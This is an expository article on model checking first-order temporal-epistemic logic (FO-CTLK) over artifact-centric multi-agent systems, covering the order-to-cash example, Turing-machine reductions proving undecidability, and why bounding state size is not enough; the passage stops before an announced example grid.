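# Undecidable and decidable cases of model checking first-order temporal-epistemic logic over infinite-state multi-agent systems

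## Agents that act on changing databases, and the logic that describes them

Model checking means deciding whether a system satisfies a formula. The system is typically a design for a circuit, protocol or program, represented as a set of states with transitions between them. The formula expresses a property the designer wants, for instance that every request eventually gets a reply.

In a multi-agent system that acts on a database, each state consists of tables of data that the agents read and change. The formula being checked can quantify over the values in the tables and express what happens over time and what each agent knows. The values usually come from an infinite set, such as all strings of characters, so the system can have infinitely many states. For systems of this kind, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, and most research looks for restrictions under which one does.

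### Model checking when the states are finite in number

*Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, dates the field to 1981, when Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France founded it independently. A model checking algorithm takes a model of a design and a specification in temporal logic, and determines whether the model satisfies the specification. If it does not, the algorithm also produces a counterexample, an execution that leads to the fault. Because the system is part of the input, this problem differs from the older logical question of whether a formula is true in any system at all.

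If a system has finitely many states, a model checker can check whether some run leads to a state where an alarm sounds by first marking every such state. It then repeatedly marks every state that has a transition into a marked state, until a round adds no new marks. This process ends because each earlier round marks at least one more of the finitely many states, and the property holds if the initial state is marked. Other temporal operators have similar procedures, and the model checker handles nested formulas by starting with the innermost subformulas. *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems using temporal logic specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, gave an algorithm whose running time is linear in both the size of the specification and the size of the state graph.

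In practice, the graph is large. A program with n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ states, which is called the state explosion problem. *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) describes a protocol that lets diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill without learning who. With about eight diners, the model has about 10³⁶ states, but model checkers could still verify it because they work on compact descriptions of whole sets of states.

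Checking a larger finite system may take more time and memory, but a procedure still exists that ends with the right answer, so the problem is decidable. A yes-or-no problem is decidable when a single algorithm halts on every input with the correct answer, and undecidable when no such algorithm exists. The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Undecidability applies to the whole family of inputs, so it doesn't rule out settling a particular case. An undecidable problem may also have a one-sided procedure, which can confirm a property but never refute it, or the reverse.

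Clarke's talk *Model Checking: My 27-year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem* described model checking as a technique for systems "that are finite-state or that have finite-state abstractions". Database systems with infinitely many states may therefore be checkable if they have finite abstractions. A finite abstraction is a finite system built from an infinite one so that checking the finite system gives information about the infinite one.

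### Two ancestors: interpreted systems and business artifacts

The model of agents, called an interpreted system, comes from the logic of knowledge. Lomuscio and Penczek recount that Parikh and Ramanujam, Halpern and Moses, and Rosenschein developed it independently, and that Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi later popularised it. Each agent has a private local state and a protocol, which determines from that state alone which actions the agent may perform. An agent knows whatever is true in every situation where it would have the same local state.

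The model of data comes from business software, where an artifact is a business record, such as a purchase order or an invoice, together with its lifecycle, the changes it may go through between creation and deletion. Software engineers had mostly described services by their processes and left out the data. The artifact approach gives processes and data equal weight, which makes verification much harder because the data now affects which steps are possible.

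Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi joined these lines of work in a series of papers from 2011 to 2014. *A Computationally-Grounded Semantics for Artifact-Centric Systems and Abstraction Results* (2011) gives artifact systems a semantics with agents and knowledge. *Verification of Deployed Artifact Systems via Data Abstraction* (2011) leaves out the agents and admits only formulas that carry no value from one moment to another. *An Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Artifact-Centric Systems* (2012) lifts that limit on formulas. The fullest account is the journal article *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (2014), which adds an operator for common knowledge. A 2013 preprint under the same title also covers restricted classes of formulas, which the published version omits.

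### The order-to-cash scenario and its tables

The main example in the 2014 article is based on the business process of an IBM customer. In the example, a customer draws up a purchase order for a product and submits it to a manufacturer. The manufacturer prepares a material order, which lists the components it needs, and sends it to a supplier. If the supplier rejects the material order, the manufacturer deletes it and submits a new one. If the supplier accepts it, the supplier delivers the components and the manufacturer assembles the product, then ships it if the customer has paid.

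Four tables hold the data.

| Table | Columns | Agents that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | product code, budget | customer |
| PO (purchase orders) | id, product code, offer, status | customer, manufacturer |
| MO (material orders) | id, product code, price, status | manufacturer, supplier |
| Materials | material code, cost | supplier |

The status column records an order's current stage. A purchase order is prepared, then pending, paid, and finally shipped, after which the customer can delete it. A material order starts in preparation and is then submitted. The supplier accepts or rejects it, and an accepted order is then shipped. The manufacturer can delete rejected or shipped material orders.

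A *database schema* is a finite set of relation symbols, each with an arity, or number of columns. In the scenario, PO and MO have arity 4, and Products and Materials have arity 2. The *interpretation domain* U is the set of values that can appear in the tables, which in the scenario is the infinite set of all alphanumeric strings. A *database instance* assigns to each relation symbol a finite table with values from U.

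The *active domain* of an instance is the set of values that occur in its tables. Suppose Products contains the single row (lamp, 90), PO contains the single row (k7, lamp, 90, pending), and the other tables are empty. The active domain is then {lamp, 90, k7, pending}, four of the infinitely many values in U. Since a schema has finitely many symbols and each table is finite, every active domain is finite. A finite set of constants, including status words such as "shipped", has a fixed meaning in every state. Formulas cannot mention any other value by name.

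### Agents and the systems they form

Belardinelli and colleagues define an agent as a triple ⟨D, Act, Pr⟩. D is the agent's local schema, and each of its local states is an instance of D. Act is a finite set of action types with parameters, such as createPO(id, pcode). Replacing the parameters with values from U gives a ground action, such as createPO(k7, lamp). The protocol Pr maps each local state to the set of ground actions that the agent may perform in it. For example, the customer may perform createPO(id, pcode) only if the Products table lists the product code pcode with some budget.

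An *artifact-centric multi-agent system*, or AC-MAS, is a triple ⟨Ag, s₀, τ⟩ consisting of a finite set Ag of agents A₀, …, Aₙ, an initial global state s₀, and a global transition function τ. A global state s = ⟨l₀, …, lₙ⟩ lists every agent's local instance at one moment. In the general definition, A₀ is the environment, an agent that normally holds all the artifacts, but the order-to-cash model lists only the customer, the manufacturer and the supplier as agents.

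All agents act at once. Given a global state and one ground action per agent, each permitted by that agent's protocol, τ returns the set of possible next states. For example, the customer might perform createPO(k7, lamp) while the manufacturer declares material order m1 finished and the supplier accepts material order m2. In the next state, the customer's and manufacturer's copies of the PO table both have a new row for k7 with the status "prepared", m1 has gone from "preparation" to "submitted", m2 has gone from "submitted" to "accepted", and nothing else has changed. An agent chooses its action based on its own tables, but the action can change other agents' tables.

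If some permitted joint action leads from s to s′, then s′ is a successor of s, written s → s′. A *run* is an infinite sequence s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → …, and a state is *reachable* if it lies on some run from the initial state. The definition requires every state to have a successor, which a modeller can ensure by giving each agent a "skip" action that changes nothing.

Knowledge depends on which global states an agent can tell apart. Two global states s and s′ are *indistinguishable* for agent Aᵢ, written s ∼ᵢ s′, if the agent's local instance has the same rows with the same values in both. A supplier can therefore tell apart two states that differ only in the price on one material order, but not two states that differ only in a customer's budget, because the supplier has no Products table. Agents have no memory or clock beyond what their tables contain, so an agent can remember a deleted order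 only by keeping a row about it.

### The language FO-CTLK

The specification language combines three older logics. First-order logic describes the tables within one state. CTL, the branching-time logic of Clarke and Emerson, describes how the system can evolve. Epistemic logic contributes an operator for each agent's knowledge. The combination has the name FO-CTLK, and its formulas φ follow this grammar:

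φ ::= ψ | ¬φ | φ → φ | ∀x φ | AX φ | A φ U φ | E φ U φ | Kᵢ φ | C φ

In the grammar, ψ stands for any first-order formula over the schema, built from equalities and atoms such as PO(x, y, z, shipped) using negation, implication and quantification over values. The index i runs from 1 to n, so the environment has no knowledge operator. "And", "or" and "there exists" (∃) are the usual abbreviations. A *sentence* is a formula with no free variables, meaning that a quantifier governs every variable.

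Whether a formula is true depends on the system, the state s, and an assignment σ, which gives each variable a value from U. An atom is true in s under σ if the row it describes is in the table for its relation symbol, which is the union of all the agents' tables for that symbol. An equality is true if its two sides denote the same value. Negation and implication work as usual. The remaining clauses are as follows.

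| Formula | Condition for its truth in state s under σ |
|---|---|
| ∀x φ | φ is true in s for every choice of x from the active domain of s |
| AX φ | φ is true in the next state on every run from s |
| A φ U φ′ | on every run from s, φ′ is true at some point, and φ is true at all points before it |
| E φ U φ′ | on at least one run from s, the same holds |
| Kᵢ φ | φ is true in every reachable state s′ with s ∼ᵢ s′ |
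| C φ | φ is true in every state that a chain of steps s ∼ᵢ s′ ∼ⱼ s″ … can reach, with any agents in any order |

The abbreviation EF φ means that some run from the current state reaches a state where φ is true, and AF φ means that every run does. AG φ means that φ is true in the current state and in every later state of every run. EX φ means that φ is true in some immediate successor of the current state.

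C φ expresses common knowledge of φ, which means that everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows φ, and so on without end. Each further "everybody knows" adds one link to the chain in the table.

The clause for ∀x restricts the quantifier to the active domain of the state where the formula is evaluated. In their first paper of 2011, Belardinelli and colleagues let quantifiers range over all of U. The later choice is useful in practice because a first-order formula about a single state can be evaluated by a finite check on finite tables. Belardinelli and colleagues maintain that this form of quantification is enough for the specifications people want to write and helps keep the problem decidable under the restrictions they go on to study.

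The temporal operators concern only what happens from s onward, whereas the knowledge operator Kᵢ concerns every reachable state in which agent i's tables are the same as in s, including states on other runs and states that occurred earlier. This difference matters for decidability.

A system P satisfies φ, written P ⊨ φ, if φ is true in the initial state s₀ under every assignment. The 2014 article instead describes model checking as the search for an assignment that makes φ true in s₀. If φ is a sentence, both versions give the same answer, because its truth doesn't depend on the assignment.

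### A value that travels

The strength of FO-CTLK, and much of the difficulty with it, lies in the freedom to put a quantifier outside a temporal or epistemic operator and use its variable inside. One of the order-to-cash specifications does this with both kinds of operator:

AG ∀id, pc ( ∃pr, s MO(id, pc, pr, s) → EF K_c ∃o PO(id, pc, o, shipped) )

The formula means that whenever a material order exists, some continuation leads to a state in which the customer knows that the purchase order with the same id and product code has shipped. Suppose that a reachable state contains the material order (k7, lamp, 40, submitted). The universal quantifier binds id to k7 and pc to lamp. The operator EF then requires a later state t in which the customer knows that this order has shipped. Under K_c, this means that in every state t′ where the customer's tables are the same as in t, the PO table must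 contain a row (k7, lamp, o, shipped) for some offer o.

Throughout this search, k7 and lamp stay fixed, while the offer o is chosen anew from the active domain of each t′. Nothing requires k7 to be present in t. The material order it came from may be gone by then, and if no purchase order contains k7 either, the atom is false.

The formula AG ( ∃id, pc, pr, s MO(id, pc, pr, s) → EF ∃id, pc, o PO(id, pc, o, shipped) ) quantifies its variables again after EF, so they need not refer to the same order. It is true if, whenever a material order exists, some order can eventually ship, even if a particular customer's order never does. To follow one order through time, a formula has to quantify the order's id outside the temporal operator and use it inside.

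Belardinelli and colleagues read the first formula as requiring that the customer "will eventually know" of the shipment. This is stronger than what EF expresses, because "eventually" suggests that the customer learns of it in every run, while EF requires only one such run. The stronger requirement fails in the scenario because a customer who performs "skip" forever never pays, so the manufacturer never ships. They report that a manual check showed the specification to be false, but they don't give a run that shows why.

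A second specification concerns the manufacturer:

AG ∀id, pc ( ∃pr, s MO(id, pc, pr, s) → K_m ∃o, s′ PO(id, pc, o, s′) )

The formula requires that, at every reachable state and for every material order, the manufacturer knows that a purchase order with the same id and product code exists. The id and product code are taken from the current state and used in every state that the manufacturer cannot distinguish from it, without any passage of time. The manufacturer has its own PO table, so if the matching row is in that table, it is also there in every indistinguishable state, and the manufacturer therefore knows that the purchase order exists.

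The manufacturer cannot tell from a missing row in its own table that an atom is false, because the row could still be in the customer's table and the truth of an atom depends on the union of the two. The hand check showed this specification to be true. However, the informal description of the process lets the manufacturer delete a material order only after the purchase order is gone, so the specification holds only if the formal model rules out any moment at which the material order exists without the purchase order.

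The logic can also express secrecy. The formula K_c ∀pc AG ¬∃b K_s Products(pc, b) means that the customer knows that, for every product, the supplier will never know its budget. Modelling such properties takes some care, because under the definitions above an agent knows anything that is true in all reachable states compatible with its tables, including whatever the system's design fixes. If the system has a single initial state and no action ever changes the product catalogue, then every reachable state contains the same budgets, and the supplier "knows" them without having seen them.

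A model in which budgets can be secret therefore needs several possible catalogues. It can have them despite its single initial state because, as Belardinelli and colleagues note, τ can begin with transitions from s₀ to any finite set of starting states. They list the secrecy property among those that hold in the scenario, and it can hold only in a model of this kind.

### Infinitely many states, and still a finite input

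Every state of an AC-MAS consists of finitely many finite tables. If U is finite, there are also only finitely many states. A table with q columns has m^q possible rows if U has m values, and any set of these rows is a possible table, so there are 2^(m^q) possible tables. For ten values and the four columns of PO, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tables. Model checking over a finite U is therefore decidable, although the number of states can be very large.

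If U is infinite, a system can have infinitely many states even when each state holds very little data. Suppose the schema has one table with one column, and the table always contains exactly one value. The system can then have a different state for every element of U. In the order-to-cash scenario, the infinity comes from the parameters of actions. When the customer creates a purchase order, any unused string can serve as its id, so a single state has infinitely many successors. Belardinelli and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a fixed limit on the number of values per state does not make the state space finite, because infinitely many finite subsets of U are within the limit.

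The marking procedure for finite systems fails on infinite ones because no one can list all the states to mark. Even when a program can generate the states one at a time, the rounds of marking may never end.

An algorithm needs a finite input, so it is given a finite description of the infinite system instead of the system itself. The agents, their schemas, their action types and the initial state of an AC-MAS are already finite. The protocols and the transition function have infinitely many possible arguments, but if they are computable, each can be described by a program, such as a Turing machine, which is a finite text that determines all the function's values.

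In practice the text can be short. In the order-to-cash model a single first-order formula states when the customer may perform createPO(id, pcode):

∃b Products(pcode, b) ∧ ¬∃p, o, s PO(id, p, o, s)

The product must be in the catalogue, and no existing purchase order may have the same id as the new one. This single condition determines which of infinitely many ground actions the customer may perform in each of infinitely many local states.

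A finite description of an AC-MAS can be given to an algorithm as input, together with an FO-CTLK formula. The model checking problem is to decide whether the system satisfies the formula. Belardinelli and colleagues state as a theorem that this problem is undecidable. Their proof sketch relies on the fact that an AC-MAS can simulate any Turing machine step by step in its tables, and that a formula can express that the machine halts.

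## How a Turing machine is encoded in the agents' database

Belardinelli and colleagues only sketch their proof that model checking AC-MAS against FO-CTLK is undecidable. For the details, they refer to a construction in *Specification and verification of data-driven Web applications* (Deutsch, Sui and Vianu, 2007). That construction was made for a different model, in which the set of values is fixed before a run begins. An AC-MAS can introduce new values during a run, so the construction needs some changes, most of which simplify it.

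The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. A mechanical translation turns any Turing machine T with input I into an AC-MAS that satisfies a certain formula if and only if T halts on I. A decision procedure for model checking could therefore be used to decide halting.

No program can always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose such a program H existed. We could then build a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p halts on its own text. D loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When we run D on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H answers that it doesn't, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

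### A tape in four tables

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many machine states. For each combination of machine state and symbol under the head, an instruction specifies the symbol to write, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and the next machine state. The tape has a first cell but no last one, and all cells beyond the input start blank. The machine halts when it enters the state "halt".

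By convention, the machine has an instruction for every combination of state and symbol except those with the state "halt", and it never moves left from the first cell. A special mark in that cell is enough to prevent such a move. These conventions avoid some special cases.

The tape is infinite, but after any number of steps the head has visited only finitely many cells, so finite tables can hold everything that matters. A single agent with four tables is enough:

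- Next(x, y): cell y is the right neighbour of cell x.
- Symbol(x, c): cell x contains the symbol c.
- Head(x): the head is on cell x.
- State(q): the machine is in state q.

The tape symbols and machine states are constants because they appear by name in the instructions. Cell names can be any values from the infinite domain U. In the initial state, the tables describe the input with one cell per symbol, or a single blank cell if the input is empty. The head is on the first cell, and State contains the machine's starting state. The names of these initial cells also count as constants.

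The agent has one action for each instruction of the machine, one action that lengthens the tape, and "skip".

| Action | Condition for performing it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| move right (x, y), for an instruction "in state q, reading a: write b, go right, enter q′" | State(q) ∧ Head(x) ∧ Symbol(x, a) ∧ Next(x, y) | b replaces a in cell x, the head moves from x to y, q′ replaces q |
| move left (x, y), for an instruction "in state q, reading a: write b, go left, enter q′" | State(q) ∧ Head(x) ∧ Symbol(x, a) ∧ Next(y, x) ∧ ∃z Next(x, z) | the same, with y now the left neighbour of x |
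| append (x, z) | ¬State(halt) ∧ Head(x) ∧ ¬∃y Next(x, y) ∧ ¬∃v v = z | Next gains the row (x, z) and Symbol gains the row (z, blank) |
| skip | no other action is possible | nothing changes |

The agent appends a blank cell whenever the head is on the last cell in the tables, even if the next instruction moves left. The extra cell doesn't affect the simulation, because the machine's tape also has a blank cell there. Moving in either direction requires the head's cell to have a right neighbour, so the agent never has a choice between appending and moving.

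The last part of the condition for "append", ¬∃v v = z, requires z to be a fresh name. Quantifiers in FO-CTLK range over the active domain, so ∃v v = z is true exactly when the value of z occurs somewhere in the current tables, whereas in ordinary first-order logic it is true for every z. The full condition also requires z to differ from each of the finitely many constants, so that no cell gets the name "halt" or "blank".

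First-order formulas can also express the effects if they may refer to the tables before the action and to primed copies for the tables after it. For the State table, the effect of a move is State′(q′) ∧ ∀u (State′(u) → u = q′). Similar formulas specify the other three tables, including their unchanged rows. The description is about as long as the machine's list of instructions, and a simple program can produce it.

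### A machine that halts after three steps

Consider a machine with the states A, B and halt, the symbols "blank" and 1, and these instructions:

- In A, reading blank: write 1, go right, enter B.
- In B, reading blank: write 1, go left, enter A.
- In A, reading 1: leave the 1, go right, enter halt.

The machine never reads 1 in state B during this run, so the instruction for that case can be anything. The machine starts in state A on an empty tape whose first cell is named c0. The agent has to pick two fresh names during the run, and here it picks w5 and r2.

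| | Action just performed | Next | Symbol | Head | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (initial state) | empty | (c0, blank) | c0 | A |
| s₁ | append (c0, w5) | (c0, w5) | (c0, blank), (w5, blank) | c0 | A |
| s₂ | move right (c0, w5) | (c0, w5) | (c0, 1), (w5, blank) | w5 | B |
| s₃ | append (w5, r2) | (c0, w5), (w5, r2) | (c0, 1), (w5, blank), (r2, blank) | w5 | B |
| s₄ | move left (w5, c0) | (c0, w5), (w5, r2) | (c0, 1), (w5, 1), (r2, blank) | c0 | A |
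| s₅ | move right (c0, w5) | (c0, w5), (w5, r2) | (c0, 1), (w5, 1), (r2, blank) | w5 | halt |

In s₀, the head is on the only cell, so the agent must append a cell before the machine can take its first step. The same happens in s₂. From s₄ the machine can move at once, because c0 already has a right neighbour. In s₅ only "skip" is possible, so the run stays there forever.

The machine takes three steps and the system takes five. Since State contains "halt" in s₅, the formula EF State(halt) is true in s₀.

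The specific names w5 and r2 do not matter. From s₀ the agent could have appended a cell with any of infinitely many other names, so s₀ has infinitely many successors. These successors are all isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one renaming of values that leaves the constants fixed turns the tables of one into the tables of any other.

### The proof in both directions

The claim is that the machine halts on its input if and only if the system satisfies EF State(halt).

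A configuration of the machine consists of its current state, the tape contents and the head position. A system state *represents* a configuration if four conditions hold. The rows of Next link all the cells into a single line that starts at the first cell and never repeats a cell. Symbol has exactly one row for each cell, its symbols match those on the tape, and the tape is blank beyond the last cell in the tables. Head contains only the cell where the head is. State contains only the current machine state.

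The initial state represents the starting configuration. Now suppose that some system state s represents a configuration.

If the machine state is "halt", only "skip" is possible, and the next system state is s again.

If the machine has not halted and the head is on the last cell of the line, only "append" is possible. The new cell's name occurs nowhere in s, so the line gets one cell longer and stays a line. The new cell is blank, as is the corresponding cell of the tape. Every successor of s therefore represents the same configuration as s.

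If the machine has not halted and the head has a right neighbour, exactly one instruction fits the machine state and the symbol, and the tables Head and Next leave only one choice for x and y. So there is only one successor, which represents the machine's next configuration.

For the first direction, suppose the machine halts after N steps. Starting from s₀, let the agent append a cell whenever the head is on the last one, and otherwise perform the move the instruction prescribes. A fresh name is always available, because U is infinite and the active domain of each state is finite. After "append" the head is no longer on the last cell, so the agent appends at most once before each move. After at most 2N transitions, the system reaches a state that represents the machine's halting configuration. State(halt) is true there, so EF State(halt) is true in s₀.

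For the other direction, suppose that EF State(halt) is true in s₀. Then there is a finite path s₀ → s₁ → … → s_k with State(halt) true in s_k. By the three cases above, every state on this path represents a configuration that the machine reaches from its start. The configuration represented by s_k has the machine state "halt", so the machine halts.

The second direction depends on fresh names. If "append" could reuse an old name, the agent might choose c0 instead of r2 in the transition from s₂ to s₃. The row (w5, c0) in Next would then turn the line into a loop, and Symbol would list both 1 and "blank" for c0. The system could then follow instructions that the real machine never follows, and might reach "halt" when the machine does not.

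*Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (2012) gives a similar proof for a model in which the designer cannot require a name to be fresh. New values come from calls to outside services, which may return any value. The system discards transitions that break certain constraints on the tables, and the proof uses this to keep the tape cells in a single line. One constraint forbids two rows of the neighbour table from having the same right-hand cell, so the system discards the transition if the service returns the name of a cell that already has a left neighbour.

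The first cell of the tape has no left neighbour, so the constraint alone would not stop the service from returning it. The proof therefore adds a dummy cell 0 and the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), where 1 is the first real cell. Now 0 and 1 both have left neighbours, so the service cannot return either. This construction is necessary because no first-order condition on a neighbour table can express that the table forms one unbroken line. The way the table grows has to produce the line, and the same is true of Next in the AC-MAS.

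### Where Deutsch, Sui and Vianu get their tape

The systems of Deutsch and colleagues are Web sites. Each run has a fixed database and changing state tables. At each step the site offers the user some options, the user picks at most one row for each input, and rules update the state tables. A site satisfies a property if every run over every finite database satisfies it.

The encoding stores the whole tape in one table T with four columns. A row T(x, y, u, v) means that cell x contains u and the next cell is y. The entry v is the machine state if the head is on x, and a filler symbol otherwise. Since a run can use only the values in its database, the tape has to be laid out before the computation begins. In the first phase, the user picks unused database values one at a time, and the site links each one to the end of the tape. This phase ends when the user picks nothing or no values are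 left. In the second phase, the rules carry out the machine's instructions on T. If the head reaches the end of the tape, T stops changing.

Each run of such a site has a finite tape and passes through only finitely many different configurations. But the property is checked over all databases, and there is no limit on how many cells a database can supply. A machine that halts visits only finitely many cells, so some database is large enough for its whole computation. The machine therefore fails to halt if and only if every run over every database satisfies ∀x ∀y ∀u G ¬T(x, y, u, h), where G means "at every point of the run" and h is the halting state. An AC-MAS has one initial state and no databases to vary, so "append" has to lengthen the tape during the run.

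Deutsch and colleagues used Trakhtenbrot's theorem, not a Turing machine, to prove that their general problem is undecidable. The theorem states that no algorithm can determine whether a first-order sentence φ is true in some finite database. If a site has a rule that sets a flag when φ is true in its database, the flag stays unset in every run exactly when φ has no finite model. They had found a decision procedure for sites whose rules obey a restriction, and they used a Turing machine to show that the problem becomes undecidable when that restriction is relaxed slightly.

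The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem also adapts to AC-MAS. If an agent starts with empty tables and may add any row of values from U at any time, every finite database over its schema is reachable, so the system satisfies EF φ if and only if some finite database satisfies φ. Model checking this single, simple system is therefore undecidable when the formula varies, whereas the Turing machine encoding fixes the formula and varies the system.

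### Confirming that a machine halts

The problem is undecidable, but a program can confirm EF State(halt) when it is true. The program follows the system from s₀ and checks the State table after every transition. Each "append" has infinitely many successors, but they are isomorphic, so the program can take the first unused name in some fixed order and ignore the rest. If the machine halts, the program finds "halt" after finitely many transitions and answers yes.

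If the machine never halts, the program runs forever without establishing that the answer is no. The marking procedure for finite systems could answer no because it eventually ran out of new states to mark. Here the tape can keep growing, and every longer tape is a new state.

We can often show that a particular machine runs forever. Suppose the third instruction of the example leads to B instead of "halt", and we add the instruction "in B, reading 1: leave the 1, go right, stay in B". The machine now writes a 1 at the end of the tape, moves back, then moves forward and writes another, and repeats this forever. We can tell without running it that it never halts, because none of its instructions leads to "halt".

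No procedure can confirm non-halting for every machine that does not halt. If one could, a program could run it alongside the search for "halt", alternating steps between them. For any machine, one of the two would eventually stop, so the program would decide the halting problem. Some non-halting machines are also hard to recognise. For example, a machine that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A model checker that could always handle these four tables would have to decide such questions.

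For other formulas even a one-sided procedure is out of reach. Take AG EF State(q), where q is an ordinary machine state. In the encoding, all runs are the same up to the names of cells, so this formula is true if and only if the machine enters q infinitely often. Two small changes to a machine T show what this implies:

- Let T₁ work like T, but pass through a new state q after each step of T. T₁ enters q infinitely often if and only if T does not halt. A procedure that could confirm AG EF State(q) would therefore confirm non-halting.
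- Let T₂ work like T, but start to pass through q again and again at the moment when T would halt. T₂ enters q infinitely often if and only if T halts. A procedure that could refute AG EF State(q) would again confirm non-halting.

So no procedure can confirm this formula whenever it is true, and none can refute it whenever it is false.

### The form of the halting formula

The FO-CTLK formula EF State(halt) has no variables, no knowledge operator and only one temporal operator. It belongs to two of the fragments that Belardinelli and colleagues define in their preprint in the hope of making model checking easier.

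The formula EF State(halt) belongs to two fragments of the logic. The first is the sentence-atomic fragment, in which temporal formulas are built from first-order sentences, so no quantifier outside a temporal operator binds a variable inside it. State(halt) is a sentence because "halt" is a constant. The second is the existential fragment, whose formulas assert only that some run or some indistinguishable state exists, with negation allowed only inside the first-order parts. EF State(halt) belongs to this fragment because EF asserts that some run exists and the formula contains no negation. Model checking is therefore undecidable for both fragments over unrestricted systems. It is also undecidable for the universal fragment, because that fragment contains the negated formula AG ¬State(halt).

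Even with a small schema, the problem can be undecidable. *Recency-Bounded Verification of Dynamic Database-Driven Systems (Extended Version)* (2016) shows this for reaching a given control state when the schema has two one-column tables and some yes-or-no flags, and the rules use first-order queries. The proof encodes two-counter machines, whose halting problem is undecidable. The number of rows in a one-column table represents the value of a counter. Adding a fresh value raises the counter by one, deleting a value lowers it by one, and a first-order query can test whether the table is empty. With one two-column table and three one-column tables, the problem is undecidable even when the queries contain no negation. Solomakhin, Montali and colleagues (2013) showed in *Verification of Artifact-Centric Systems* that the linked tape can also be encoded in GSM, an IBM artifact language made for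 business users.

The conditions and effects in the table of actions only compare values for equality and look them up in tables, and they mention no value by name except the constants. The system therefore does not get its power from the particular values in its tables, for instance by hiding information in the spelling of a cell's name. Replacing w5 with v8 throughout s₂, s₃ and the action between them still gives a transition of the system.

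A system is called uniform if every such renaming preserves its transitions, and Belardinelli and colleagues prove that every system with first-order conditions and effects of this sort is uniform. The encoding therefore shows that both fragments remain undecidable over uniform systems. However, it requires states that can hold more and more values as the machine uses more tape.

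## Why limiting the size of each state is not enough

One way to rule out a growing tape is to limit how many values a state can hold. Belardinelli and colleagues call an AC-MAS *b-bounded*, for a natural number b, if no reachable state contains more than b distinct values. A system is bounded if it is b-bounded for some b.

Limiting the size of each state has a practical motive. In their 2011 paper on deployed systems, Belardinelli and colleagues argued that a running system has only its machine's memory, so each state can contain only a limited number of values.

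The tape encoding cannot prove undecidability when the bound on state size is known. It gives every tape cell its own name, so a b-bounded system has at most b cells. A Turing machine with s machine states and t tape symbols that stays within k cells has at most s · k · tᵏ configurations. For three machine states, two symbols and ten cells, that is 30,720. After 30,720 steps the machine has either halted or repeated a configuration, and a machine that repeats a configuration never halts. Halting is therefore decidable for machines that stay within a known number of cells, so a proof that model checking is undecidable for bounded systems has to store the tape somewhere else.

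### What the bound leaves unlimited

A bounded system can still have infinitely many states, because the bound applies to each state separately. *Decidability of Model Checking Non-Uniform Artifact-Centric Quantified Interpreted Systems* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2013) gives a small example. The schema has one table P with one column, and the values are the natural numbers. At first P contains only 0, and each transition replaces the number n in P with n + 1. The system is 1-bounded because P always contains exactly one number.

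*Verification of Non-Uniform and Unbounded Artifact-Centric Systems* (2014) has a version with three agents that pass the counter around. Agent 0 starts with the number 0, then agent 1 has 1, agent 2 has 2, agent 0 has 3, and so on. Each state still contains only one value. In a variant, agent 2 also has a table that pairs the current number with every earlier one. After n transitions the state contains n + 1 values, so this variant is not b-bounded for any b.

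Even the one-value counter needs more and more memory, because larger numbers have more digits. Belardinelli and colleagues point out that b-bounded systems, seen as programs, are in general memory-unbounded. A limit on memory would be much stronger. A system that stores its state in M bits has at most 2ᴹ states, so model checking it is decidable. The argument from deployed machines therefore supports a stronger assumption than boundedness, since a real machine also limits the length of each value. But one kilobyte allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, whereas a bound on the number of distinct values can be small however long the values are.

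The order-to-cash scenario is unbounded, because the customer can create one purchase order after another. Belardinelli and colleagues express this with a formula of the form EF ∃x₁ … ∃xₜ₊₁ (x₁, …, xₜ₊₁ are all different), which is true in the scenario for every t. A designer could bound the system by limiting how many orders can exist at once, but the system could still go through infinitely many order ids, since each deleted order makes room for a new one.

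Boundedness gives some hope that model checking is decidable. Every state of a b-bounded system is isomorphic to one whose values all come from the constants and b other fixed names. Only finitely many database instances use just those values, so the infinitely many states have only finitely many patterns. If isomorphic states always had matching successors, a model checker could work with one state for each pattern.

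### One tape cell in each state

In the same 2013 paper, Belardinelli and Lomuscio proved that model checking bounded systems is undecidable, even for formulas without knowledge operators. Their systems consist only of a schema, an interpretation domain, an initial instance and a transition relation between instances, with no agents or actions. The result also holds for AC-MAS, because a single agent with one action can have any such relation as its transition function.

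The proof again encodes a Turing machine, but it spreads the computation over many states. Each state describes one tape cell n at one time step m, using four tables:

| Table | Contents |
|---|---|
| C | the pair (n, m) |
| Q | a machine state |
| S | the symbol in cell n at step m |
| H | no columns; it is true or false, and is true if the head is on cell n at step m |

We write D(n, m) for this state. It contains at most four values (n, m, one machine state and one symbol), so the system is 4-bounded however much tape the machine uses.

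The initial state is D(0, 0), which contains the first input symbol, the machine's starting state and the head. The system can then move along the tape at step 0, through D(1, 0), D(2, 0) and so on. These states contain the rest of the input and then blank cells. They all have the starting state in Q, and none has the head. Every D(n, m) also has a transition to D(n, m + 1), which describes the same cell one step later. A run can therefore move right any number of cells at step 0 and then follow a single cell through time.

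The contents of D(n, m + 1) depend on where the head is at step m:

- **The head is on cell n.** The machine's instruction gives a new symbol and a new machine state, which go into S and Q. H becomes false, since the head moves away.
- **The head is on cell n + 1 and moves left.** Cell n keeps its symbol, Q receives the new machine state, and H becomes true.
- **The head is on cell n − 1 and moves right.** The effect on cell n is the same as when the head arrives from the other side.
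- **The head is not on cell n or either neighbour.** Only the step number changes.

The published list omits the case where the head is on a neighbouring cell and moves away from the cell being updated. There, too, only the step number should change. Two smaller errors are also easy to fix. The case with the head on cell n sets H to false at step m instead of step m + 1. The cases assume that S contains a symbol, but blank cells have an empty S table, so the example below uses the constant "blank".

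The example machine starts in state A on an empty tape and halts after three steps. Each entry in the grid is a separate state of the system.

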